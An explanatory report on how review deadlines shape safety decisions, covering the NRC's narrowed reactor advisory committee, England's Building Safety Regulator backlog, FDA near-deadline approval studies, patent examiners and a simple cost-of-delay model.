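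Moving a deadline also makes the next one less believable. The EU postponed its deadlines for in vitro diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation, in 2022 and again in 2024. A manufacturer that invested early to meet the original date paid for a stricter review while its competitors carried on under their old certificates. Another company might reasonably decide to wait for the next extension.

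In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision of the device rules that would end the five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would review devices periodically instead of recertifying them. That would reduce the work needed for products already on the market and leave more time for new ones. How much this would reduce safety would depend on how thorough the periodic reviews were.

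### The experts examine less

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets independent advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which Congress created in 1957. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is separate from the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. By law it must review new reactors and proposed safety standards. An applicant for a new reactor therefore has to wait for the committee's report, but the commissioners don't have to follow its advice.

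*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to write rules that set fixed deadlines for its decisions. The agency must make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. Each period begins with the first required step, and only a failure by the applicant should stop it, so an adviser's illness or full diary wouldn't extend the deadline. The order doesn't grant a licence automatically if the NRC is late, but it caps the hourly fees that the agency can charge the applicant, so the NRC would have to finish the work at its own expense.

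The same order directed the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It attributed slow licensing to excessive caution and to hourly fees that rewarded long reviews, not to a shortage of experts. But a narrower remit can also help a small number of experts meet a fixed timetable. In the one-reviewer model, if a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time gets a third fewer cases, that share falls to 60% and the average wait for a three-week review falls from 27 weeks to 4.5.

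The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, had already recommended that the committee concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues, merge duplicate meetings and put placeholder dates in the schedule. Booking dates in advance would shorten the wait without removing anything from the review. Supporters of a bill to write the narrower remit into law go further. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the office of Rep. Harshbarger, argues that the committee was essential when the government had little nuclear expertise of its own, but that it now reviews nearly every application on top of the NRC's own review.

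The NRC published a rule to carry out this part of the order on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), it takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The commissioners would no longer have to send reactor licence renewal applications to the committee, and the rule drops the wording that let them refer licence amendments. The committee would also stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years and lose its power to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The notice also excludes offsite emergency planning and physical security from the committee's reviews. The commissioners could still ask the committee to study a particular matter.

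Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported the change. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), he said it reflected the committee's mission to advise on the safety of proposed advanced reactors. The committee had nine members over the past year, against a legal maximum of 15 and a new minimum of seven, and it scheduled ten meetings for 2026. In May it advertised for a new member with experience across several disciplines, which makes sense for a panel too small to have a specialist in every field.

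The committee's review of Kemmerer Unit 1, a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building in Wyoming, shows how the faster timetable worked. In July 2025 the NRC cut the schedule for the construction permit from 26 months to 19, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *NRC to review TerraPower’s construction application within 19 months* (2025). The committee finished in early November, after reviewing the application and "selected portions" of the staff's safety evaluation, according to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025). It supported the permit and cancelled an extra meeting it had reserved for later that month. NRC staff completed their own safety evaluation by 1 December, a month ahead of the accelerated schedule.

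The committee's letter also listed unfinished work, including measures against sodium fires, the seismic design and the calculation of safety margins. These gaps don't necessarily mean the review was rushed, because a construction permit allows building to begin before the design is final, and the plant needs another licence before it can operate. The committee's review of the finished design will be a better test of the shorter timetable.

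The committee probably wasn't the main cause of delay. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the NRC renewed the Robinson plant's licence in less than 12 months, its fastest such review. At the time, NRC regulations still required the agency to refer every renewal to the committee. The committee may already have been spending less time on renewals because of the order, but the requirement didn't prevent a record. The NRC also expects the new rule to save only about $390,000 a year.

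The narrower remit could still cause the committee to miss problems, because somebody has to decide which issues are novel before the committee looks at them, and a renewal that seems routine may hide a problem that nobody has thought to flag. The committee would also find it harder to raise concerns on its own initiative, since the NRC would no longer have to reply within 90 days when the committee recommends a new rule.

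The case for the change depends on the NRC having enough expertise of its own, but the agency has been losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The agency was also rewriting much of its rulebook, with 33 rulemakings under way compared with its usual three to six a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would miss the order's 18-month deadline but denied that the agency was rushing its work.

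In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight, and asked what part the ACRS had played in those reforms. The second question is fair because advising on proposed safety standards is among the few duties the ACRS keeps, and the NRC has rarely proposed so many standards at once.

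### Who waits and what is lost

| Approach | Example | If time runs out | Who waits | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clock runs | FDA advisory committees | The drug stays unapproved and the FDA misses its goal | The company and patients, if the FDA delays its decision for a meeting; nobody, if it skips the meeting | Outside advice and public discussion, if there is no meeting |
| The clock stops | EMA assessments | The count pauses for the company's answers; no licence is automatic | The company and patients, and assessors whose files arrive late | Assessment time set aside for late applications |
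| The deadline moves | EU medical devices | Older devices would have left the market, but the extension kept them on sale | Makers of new devices and the patients who might use them | Years of stricter checks on older devices |
| The remit narrows | US reactor safety committee | No licence is automatic, but the order caps the NRC's fees | Applicants for new reactors, though for less time if the committee has fewer other cases | Routine outside review of renewals and amendments |

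## What happened when England's high-rise approvals depended on outside specialists?

By law, England's Building Safety Regulator has 12 weeks to decide whether construction of a new high-rise can begin. Its original process allowed six of those weeks for assembling the team that would review the design. Andy Roe, who became the regulator's interim chair in 2025, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that such a process was unlikely to meet the 12-week limit.

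Parliament created the regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017. Before the fire, developers could often choose who checked their buildings, which gave the checkers a commercial reason not to be too strict, according to a speech in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). The Building Safety Act 2022 ended that choice for high-rises. The new system started in autumn 2023, and Oram points out that the government had published the detailed rules only six weeks earlier.

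A new high-rise has to pass three checks, or gateways: at planning, before construction and before anyone moves in. Gateway 2, the check before construction, also covers work on existing high-rises, such as replacing dangerous cladding, and the regulator has eight weeks to decide those applications. If the regulator misses a deadline at this gateway, the work still can't start.

### A new team for every application

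The regulator had little control over the outside specialists on its teams. Roe compared this to running a football team without choosing the players or knowing which game they were in. Oram reports that some applications waited five or six weeks for a team.

By Roe's count, only about 450 of the inspectors registered for high-rises were available to do the work, because another 200 or so were senior managers. At first, the regulator did not allow anyone with a lower registration to work on these applications.

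The same inspectors also had to handle a lot of minor work. A landlord had to go through gateway 2 to install a shared fire alarm in a dangerous building as a stopgap until repairs, and a hospital had to do the same to replace its fire doors. Internal works made up 952 of the 1,505 open gateway 2 cases in June 2026, when the Building Safety Regulator (2026) first published separate figures for them.

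Once a team was in place, it did much of its work by correspondence. The officials who led the cases wanted more meetings, and Roe thought one meeting could often replace four weeks of letters. Applicants complained that teams asked them for documents they had already sent, and that similar designs got very different comments depending on the team. Roe partly agreed. Building regulations specify the result a design must achieve but leave the method open, and he said two good structural engineers could reach different answers. Because each application got a new team, a developer could have the same argument about several similar towers.

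### How long applicants waited

In October 2025 Roe said the median time to a decision was 43 weeks nationally and 48 weeks in London. At least half of the decisions therefore exceeded the 12-week limit by 31 weeks or more.

The Building Safety Regulator began publishing monthly figures that autumn. The first set, *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025), lists 91 new-build applications still in the old system, covering 21,745 homes. The regulator had decided only 27 such cases in the previous 12 weeks. At that rate, the remaining 91 would have taken about 40 weeks, close to the median Roe reported.

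The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) planned to go much faster and decide 77 of the 91 cases by the end of November. By 24 November it had decided 29, according to Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025). A spokesperson said the older cases were complex and often needed extensive contact with the applicant.

The regulator had also recorded what was holding up each of the 91 cases. Some cases had more than one obstacle, so the counts total more than 91.

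| Obstacle | Number |
|---|---|
| Building inspector | 27 |
| Applicant | 11 |
| Structural engineer | 10 |
| Fire consultation required by law | 9 |
| Fire engineer | 8 |
| Expert in computer modelling of smoke and air flow | 5 |
| Fire inspector | 2 |
| The regulator itself | 2 |
| None | 25 |

Building inspectors, engineers and other specialists account for 52 of the 74 obstacles, or 70%. Applicants account for 15%. But the categories cover difficult decisions and missing information as well as staff shortages, so an entry under "building inspector" doesn't always mean that no inspector was available. The regulator had also turned away many of the worst applications by then, so applicants account for a smaller share of this list than they would in a count of everything submitted.

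### Poor applications or too few reviewers?

The regulator put much of the blame on applicants. In *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’*, an interview with Apps, the regulator's deputy director, Tim Galloway, discussed figures showing that only 31% of gateway 2 applications won approval. The regulator had found 44% invalid because they lacked required information, and the other 25% were withdrawn or rejected. Some applicants hadn't shown that the foundations could support the building. Others wanted to replace cladding but couldn't show that the new material was less combustible than the old, or that the wall could take its weight.

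The industry blamed the early lack of guidance. A high-rise design can run to thousands of drawings and documents, and Oram says each applicant had to work out how to arrange them. Applicants also found it difficult or impossible to check a case's progress. The lack of guidance is a better explanation for disorganised files than for weak foundations. In the regulator's view, the law had changed how designs were assessed but not the safety standards they had to meet.

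Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Poor applications explain why so many never reached a full review. For those that did, the list of obstacles suggests that the specialists were the main cause of delay. The two problems also overlap, because an inspector needs longer to review a confusing file, and the regulator might then record the inspector as the cause of the delay.

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reached a similar view in *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025), published on 11 December. It called the delays "unacceptable", according to Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025), but welcomed the closer scrutiny of high-rise designs. It criticised the regulator's procedures and communication as well as the quality of applications.

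The committee found that a shortage of building and fire inspectors had contributed to the delays, as had the regulator's early reliance on borrowed staff. It described an ageing workforce of inspectors struggling to meet demand, according to the trade magazine Building. Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator* reports that the committee considered long-term investment in training inspectors, fire safety professionals and structural engineers essential. The committee also wanted the government to remove work that was less critical to safety from the approval process, or simplify the process for it, partly because such work occupied specialists needed elsewhere. The government has since consulted on a lighter process for work inside individual flats and for small jobs in shared areas.

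Members of the committee asked whether the regulator should pay specialists more, but Roe doubted that it could outbid private employers. He and Charlie Pugsley, the regulator's chief executive, had both come from the London Fire Brigade, where they had paid engineers a supplement to keep them. Private employers had responded by offering double the salary.

### Taking control of the specialists' time

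In summer 2025 the regulator set up a central team, the Innovation Unit, to handle new-build applications. It brought in building inspectors on temporary contracts and hired fire engineers, so that its own managers could decide what these specialists worked on and when. In October 2025 the unit had the equivalent of nine full-time inspectors and a target of 27.

The arrangement removed much of the initial wait. In the unit's first cases, the specialists held their first team review a median of 12 working days into the process, their second after 22 and their third after 30. The cases that reached a third review therefore completed all three in about the time the old system allowed for assembling a team. Only nine cases had reached that stage by October, and they were probably the easier ones.

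Many of the unit's specialists still come from outside organisations, although people often describe it as in-house. In June 2026 the regulator counted 493 external people who had worked on its applications, including 222 building inspectors and 125 structural engineers. It had placed 64 of the 493 in the Innovation Unit or its remediation teams, including 36 inspectors equivalent to about 24 full-time staff. The reform thus changed who controlled these specialists' time more than who employed them. It also left the regulator with some part-timers, although Roe had told the committee that part-time inspectors and fire engineers inevitably caused delays.

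The regulator also began to send applications out in batches. Oram describes batching as giving similar projects to the same team, so that the regulator doesn't have to assemble a new one each time. The first batch, sent on 30 September 2025, was more mixed, with ten remediation cases (repairs such as replacing cladding) and 16 refurbishments that needed only a structural engineer. A large engineering firm finds the specialists for each batch, and an official from the regulator oversees them. The firms had asked for this arrangement because it let them divide an inspector's time between a high-rise and other work, such as a defence project. By late November, 217 cases had gone through batching.

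The regulator set up its remediation unit after its new-build team. In October 2025 it was still planning the unit, and said the main difficulty was a national shortage of qualified people, made worse by its own heavy recruitment for the new-build team. Because it had put new homes first, some of the experts who sped up their approval weren't available for occupied buildings with dangerous cladding. A broader plan to speed up remediation followed in April 2026.

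### How much did the new teams help?

Approval times for new buildings fell by about half in a year. Each cell in the table gives the median time and the share of decisions that were approvals. The figures for August 2025 come from Oram, and those for the 12 weeks to 1 August 2026 come from FIS (2026), a trade body. The rest come from the Building Safety Regulator, whose latest figures are in *Building control approval application data* (2026).

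| Period | New buildings | External remediation | Internal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 weeks, 39% | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | 44 weeks, 32% | – |
| April to June 2026 | 22 weeks, 89% | 35 weeks, 85% | 28 weeks, 73% |
| 12 weeks to 1 August 2026 | 22 weeks, 91% | 34 weeks, 85% | 32 weeks, 77% |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks, 95% | 32 weeks, 93% | 30 weeks, 91% |

In the latest figures, at least half of new-build approvals still came eight weeks or more after the legal limit, and the median time for external remediation is four times its limit.

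The drop from 43 weeks to 22 also overstates the improvement, because the regulator changed which cases it counted. By mid-2026 it reported complex cases separately, with a median of 32 weeks. From March to May, 21 complex new-build cases were decided, withdrawn or invalidated, compared with 33 ordinary cases in the Innovation Unit (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). Including the complex cases would probably raise the 22-week median noticeably.

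Old cases also distort the comparison. When the regulator decides applications that have waited more than a year, the median rises, and once those are cleared it falls even if new applications move no faster. For remediation, the overall median is 32 weeks, but the regulator says applications submitted in 2026 take 22 to 26 weeks. That range is a little low because it leaves out applications the regulator hasn't decided yet. An application submitted in January 2026 and still undecided in November had already waited about 40 weeks.

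The Innovation Unit's early results had a similar problem. Its first six final decisions took a median of 22 working days, against a target of 65. But Inside Housing reported that the unit had not yet approved anything by late November, so none of the six can have been an approval. By February 2026 its median approval time was 18 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026), and a month later it was 22 weeks. The quickest approvals come first in any new system, so the later figure is a better guide to how fast the unit works.

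By a rough calculation, the new teams' faster start accounts for between three and nine of the 21 weeks by which the median fell. Under the old system, it could take five or six weeks to assemble a team and more than eight to get a specialist's initial assessment, or about 14 weeks in all. In the Innovation Unit, the second team review came after about four and a half weeks, by which time the initial assessments were presumably in. That saves more than nine weeks in a bad case. If the old assessment would have come back promptly anyway, the saving is only the three weeks or so from assembling the team faster. Quicker replies later in the review would save more time, but the published figures don't separate their effect from those of better applications and the clearing of old cases.

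Better applications helped. The regulator says well-prepared ones progress about 50% faster than poor ones. In the second half of 2025 it worked with the Construction Leadership Council, which represents the industry, on guidance explaining how much detail a design needed and how to present it. Officials became more willing to meet applicants, and large developers got account managers. Some of this depended on specialists being available to meet at short notice, so the effects of better guidance and better access to experts aren't completely separate.

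The new teams probably had less to do with the rise in approvals. In February 2026 the Innovation Unit had approved as many of its valid applications as it had rejected, and the rest were still open. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data March 2026* (2026) gives an approval rate of 61%, and by the end of June the rate for new buildings was 89%. The unit had worked with the same kind of team throughout, but the quality of the applications and the way the regulator handled them had changed. When a design still lacked evidence after 12 weeks, the regulator now often kept working with the applicant instead of refusing the design, which produces more approvals but also longer reviews.

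The regulator also now approves many designs on condition that the developer settles certain details later, so a design it might once have refused as incomplete can now pass. In autumn 2025 it was preparing guidance that would let developers get approval for foundations before the rest of the building. Roe insisted that developers still couldn't put up a structure before the regulator had agreed its detailed design.

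The approval rates also leave out invalid and withdrawn applications. In the 12 weeks to 1 August 2026, the regulator decided 45 new-build applications and approved 41 (91%). Another 15 were invalid or withdrawn, and including them lowers the share approved to 68%. For all types of work, the share falls from 82% to about 44%, compared with the 31% that Apps discussed with Galloway. The mix of cases may have changed between the two dates, but the improvement is much smaller on this measure.

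Internal works offer a comparison because the regulator had placed its integrated specialists in the new-build and remediation teams instead. Between June and November 2026, the approval rate for internal works rose from 73% to 91%, while the median wait went from 28 weeks to 30. Better guidance and stricter checks on incoming applications could explain the higher approval rate, but they didn't shorten the wait. The comparison is rough because the June figures include hospital projects that the regulator later counted separately, and the number of open cases grew over the summer. Still, it suggests that faster decisions require access to reviewers as well as better paperwork.

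The regulator's capacity to decide new-build cases has grown more slowly than its waiting times have fallen. It made 33 decisions across the old system and the Innovation Unit in the 12 weeks to October 2025, and 42 in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, about a quarter more. Over the same year, new-build cases in progress rose from 118 to 183, excluding projects inherited from other building control bodies.

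Much of that growth came from a rush to apply before 1 October 2026, when a new charge on development, the Building Safety Levy, took effect. Applications rose from 17 in July to 34 in August and 64 in September, then fell to six in October. At 42 decisions every 12 weeks, the regulator would need about a year to decide all 183 cases. The wait should be shorter than that because some applications will be ruled invalid or withdrawn. The 20-week median covers only cases the regulator has already approved.

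There is also no evidence yet on whether the faster reviews catch as many safety problems. Gateway 3, the check before people move in, could reveal faults that the specialists missed at gateway 2. But by November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached gateway 3.

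## What do deadlines do to the quality of safety decisions?

Unlike England's building regulator, the FDA has decades of records on what happened after its approvals. When a drug proves less safe than the FDA had thought, the agency may add a *black-box warning*, the most prominent warning on a US drug label, or the drug may leave the market. Researchers have studied whether these problems are more common among drugs approved just before a goal date, and they have disagreed about the answer since 2008.

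### The first study and its correction

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress created a fee programme with goal dates for reviews, which the agency agreed to meet for nine drugs in ten. Drugs that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments got priority, and the limit for the rest was 12 months until Congress cut it to ten in 1997. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines don't explain the whole drop.

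In a March 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and coauthors James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Carpenter had also built a mathematical model of an agency that gains by meeting a deadline and loses by missing it. In the model, approvals piled up near the deadline and included more mistakes, as he explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008).

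The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the agency's drug centre, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the drugs approved at other times were a small and unusual comparison group.

Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's own records also contained errors, and he kept his conclusion. In his revised figures, the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, so a few wrong dates or missed warnings could noticeably change the result.

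### The follow-up

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first examined timing, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved.

For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it. Since the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions.

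They then studied the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They counted a drug as near-deadline if it was approved in the last two months before the deadline. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of drugs already available for the same disease and the company's experience. The ranges in this table are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

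| Later problem | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (drugs approved from 1996) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 4% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean about 12% of near-deadline drugs did. But the ranges are wide, so the increase in warnings could be small or very large, and the result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

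The comparison group is also a problem. The researchers measured approval time from a company's first application. If the FDA sent an application back for more evidence at 10 months and approved the drug at 18, the researchers counted it as an approval away from the deadline, although it had gone through an extra round of review. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the evidence that companies added in that round.

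Another weakness could hide some of the harm. The FDA can extend a goal date by three months when a company submits major new material late, and the monthly figures show smaller peaks three months after the original deadline. The FDA probably approved some of those drugs just before an extended deadline, but they were counted in the comparison group as if they had been approved without deadline pressure.

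Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the dataset contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and included some of those differences, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also disputed the 2008 study on the FDA's side, so both parties to this argument had a stake in it.

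A team including Nicholas Downing later studied 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, they found significantly more safety events among drugs approved near their deadlines (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). This is the best support for Carpenter's result because it came from other researchers. However, only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were boxed warnings and safety communications, which the FDA may issue even for a drug it was right to approve.

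The evidence that approvals bunch before the deadline holds despite this dispute. The link with later safety problems probably holds too, since two teams found it, but the 2012 ratios likely overstate its strength. There are so few withdrawals and warnings that only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so the estimates that do reach it tend to be too high.

### Less time for outside advice

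Deadlines may have reduced the FDA's use of outside experts. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that those reviewed under a deadline were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee. In the deadline years, drugs approved close to the limit also seemed less likely to have had a committee review, though this was statistically significant in only one of two models.

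In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff described a similar problem at the end of the review, when the agency consults its advisers on difficult applications and settles the label. Rushing the label can be dangerous even if approval is the right decision, because the label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients shouldn't take the drug. Advisory committees usually help with the label. They discussed it at all 26 new-drug meetings from 2008 that Carpenter and colleagues examined, and only two of those discussions were cursory.

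Committee advice can also speed up a decision. Lavertu and Weimer found that when a larger share of members voted for a drug, the FDA was more likely to approve it and did so sooner, according to the review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Some of that speed may reflect the strength of the evidence, since a drug with convincing trial results would win more votes and take less time to approve anyway.

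### The December rush

Regulators also seem to hurry before dates unrelated to their formal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied 3,312 US applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in Europe and Asia, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year.

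Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and just before major holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Formal targets can't explain this, because they differ between regulators. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a push to improve its annual figures would have produced a surge then.

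In both the US and EU data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The EU result is statistically significant, but the US result falls just short of significance with all controls included. Drugs that more people take can attract more reports, but the US difference remained after adjusting for market size. December approvals also had less time on the market than drugs approved earlier in the same year, which should have meant fewer reports.

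Cohen and colleagues considered whether regulators save their hardest cases for December. The December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or how they worked, and they hadn't spent unusually long under review. Drugs due for a decision in December under the FDA's timetable also had no more adverse effects than others, which suggests that companies weren't timing risky applications to fall due when they expected a lax review.

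Cohen and colleagues found that in years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more adverse-effect reports in the US data. The increase in the EU was similar. They used that share as a stand-in for reviewers' workload because they couldn't see how many applications were waiting. But a year with many December approvals might also be one in which officials felt they had approved too little and lowered their standards.

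Cohen and colleagues' estimate of the resulting deaths, between 1,400 and 9,000 a year in the United States and the EU, is much less certain. It is based on deaths reported as possibly linked to a drug, and such reports don't prove that the drug was responsible. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from earlier treatment, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the rush did more harm than good overall. One remedy they suggested is to hold drugs approved in a year-end rush for a final check in January.

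### Patent examiners with less time

US patent records make it possible to follow the same reviewer before and after a cut in review time, which none of these drug studies does. A patent examiner searches for earlier inventions to decide whether a new one deserves protection, and the patent office sets the number of hours allowed. Wasserman told the US Senate that each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10% to 15%. Examiners at the top grade are expected to finish in about half the time allowed at the bottom grade.

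Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions that cut their review time. This comparison is better than the one in the drug studies because it follows the same people, so differences in strictness between examiners don't affect it. The cut in time also comes from the promotion, whereas a drug may reach its deadline because it is difficult to review.

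After promotion, examiners had less time per application, scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Frakes and Wasserman also found that the additional patents were of below-average quality, which is evidence against the idea that examiners had been rejecting good inventions when they had more time.

Frakes and Wasserman studied data on 1.4 million patent applications. Examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). They estimated that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That estimate is less certain than the comparison between grades, because promotions only reduced an examiner's time.

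A promoted examiner is also more experienced. According to the law blog Written Description (2014), earlier work by Lemley and Sampat found that experienced examiners grant more patents, and that this probably isn't just because the stricter ones leave. To separate the effect of experience from that of having less time, Frakes and Wasserman divided each senior grade into two-year periods. Grants should rise gradually between promotions if experience is the cause, but jump at promotion if less time is. They warn that the two effects are very hard to separate, especially in the lower grades, where examiners often stay only briefly.

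The effect on grants may not carry over to safety reviews. As Frakes and Wasserman explain, the law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements when it arrives, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is likely to grant it. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that its product is safe and effective, so a hurried reviewer may refuse approval or ask for more evidence. The FDA's 30-day rule for starting human trials is closer to the patent system, because the trial can go ahead unless the agency objects.

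The finding that people look less closely when they have less time is more likely to apply elsewhere. But a patent examination takes 19 hours on average, while a drug review takes many months and is done by a team, whose members may catch what one person misses. The patent evidence also covers only cuts in time of up to about half, so it can't show how much an AI evaluator would miss with four days for work that often needs 20.

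### Rushed work, hard cases or needless questions?

If haste causes the safety problems, similar drugs should have more of them when reviewers are busier, and the files should contain warning signs that reviewers could have found with more time. The December results support the first prediction.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, cast doubt on the second. They used an internal FDA database of small-molecule drugs submitted from late 1997 onward and on the market before the end of 2009. Priority review and a boxed warning at approval predicted serious safety problems later, but other easily quantified information generally did not. They concluded that reviewers might not have been able to foresee the problems from the data they had.

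That conclusion goes a little too far, because outside specialists can often notice things that are hard to quantify, such as an odd pattern in a few patients' test results. A more direct test would have independent experts reread the original files without knowing when the FDA approved each drug or what happened to it afterwards. If haste was the cause, they should find more missed evidence in the files for drugs approved close to a deadline.

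The difficulty of some cases could also explain the extra risk. A difficult drug may take until the deadline to review and cause problems later, even if nobody rushed. If so, drugs approved near the deadline should already look more difficult before approval, and the extra risk should stay with drugs that need long reviews when the deadline changes. The 1997 cut in the deadline from 12 months to 10 could help to test this. Difficulty would be the better explanation if approvals in months 11 and 12 remained the risky ones, and haste would be if the risk moved to months 9 and 10.

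Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at a similar stage of review before it had deadlines. The near-deadline drugs still did worse. This counts against the hard-case explanation, although regulators also became better at detecting drug problems over those years. Carpenter and colleagues thought the differences were too stark for better detection to explain.

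A deadline may also help by stopping reviewers from asking for information they don't need. If that were its only effect, approvals would still bunch before the deadline, but the drugs approved then would be as safe as any others. The reanalysis by Schick and colleagues is consistent with this pattern, but the results from Carpenter's and Downing's teams are not. Old correspondence between the FDA and drug companies could help resolve the disagreement. If answers to questions asked late in long reviews rarely changed a dose, a warning or the decision itself, cutting those questions would have done little harm.

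A deadline could also lead reviewers to skip useless questions in easy reviews and necessary ones in hard reviews. The average effect across all drugs would then look modest, even if the harm in the hard cases was serious. Researchers could check whether approval near the deadline is riskier when the FDA's own staff disagreed about a drug or lacked the relevant expertise.

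## Who bears the cost of delay?

If an approval comes a week late, the company loses a week of sales, and the people who need the product wait a week longer. A hasty approval that lets a dangerous flaw through harms users and sometimes people who had nothing to do with the product.

| Decision | Who loses from a week's wait | Who loses from a hasty approval |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine | The company, and patients without a good alternative | Patients who take it |
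| New tower block | The developer, its lenders and builders, and people who need homes | Future residents, neighbours and firefighters |
| New cladding on an occupied block | The residents and the building's owner | The same residents |
| AI model | The developer and its customers | Users, and people who never use it |

A file that arrives late wastes the time external reviewers set aside for it, and a hasty approval can damage their reputation if they miss a flaw. But neither they nor the officials who decide bear much of the harm from a delay or an accident.

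### How long should a review last?

A simple model can compare the two kinds of loss. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a product has a 5% chance (p) of containing a serious flaw that nobody has found, and that the flaw would do $2 billion of harm (L). Each week of delay costs $10 million (c). Review reduces the remaining risk by the factor e^(−kt) after t weeks, with k = 0.25, so each week removes about 22% of whatever risk is left. The expected total cost is:

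C(t) = p × L × e^(−kt) + c × t

Without any review, the expected harm is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million.

| Weeks of review | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 2 | $61 million | $20 million | $81 million |
| 3.7 | $40 million | $37 million | $77 million |
| 6 | $22 million | $60 million | $82 million |
| 10 | $8 million | $100 million | $108 million |

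The total is lowest when a little more review would prevent exactly as much expected harm as the extra delay would cost. Setting k × p × L × e^(−kt) equal to c gives the best length:

t = ln(k × p × L / c) / k = ln(2.5) / 0.25 ≈ 3.7 weeks

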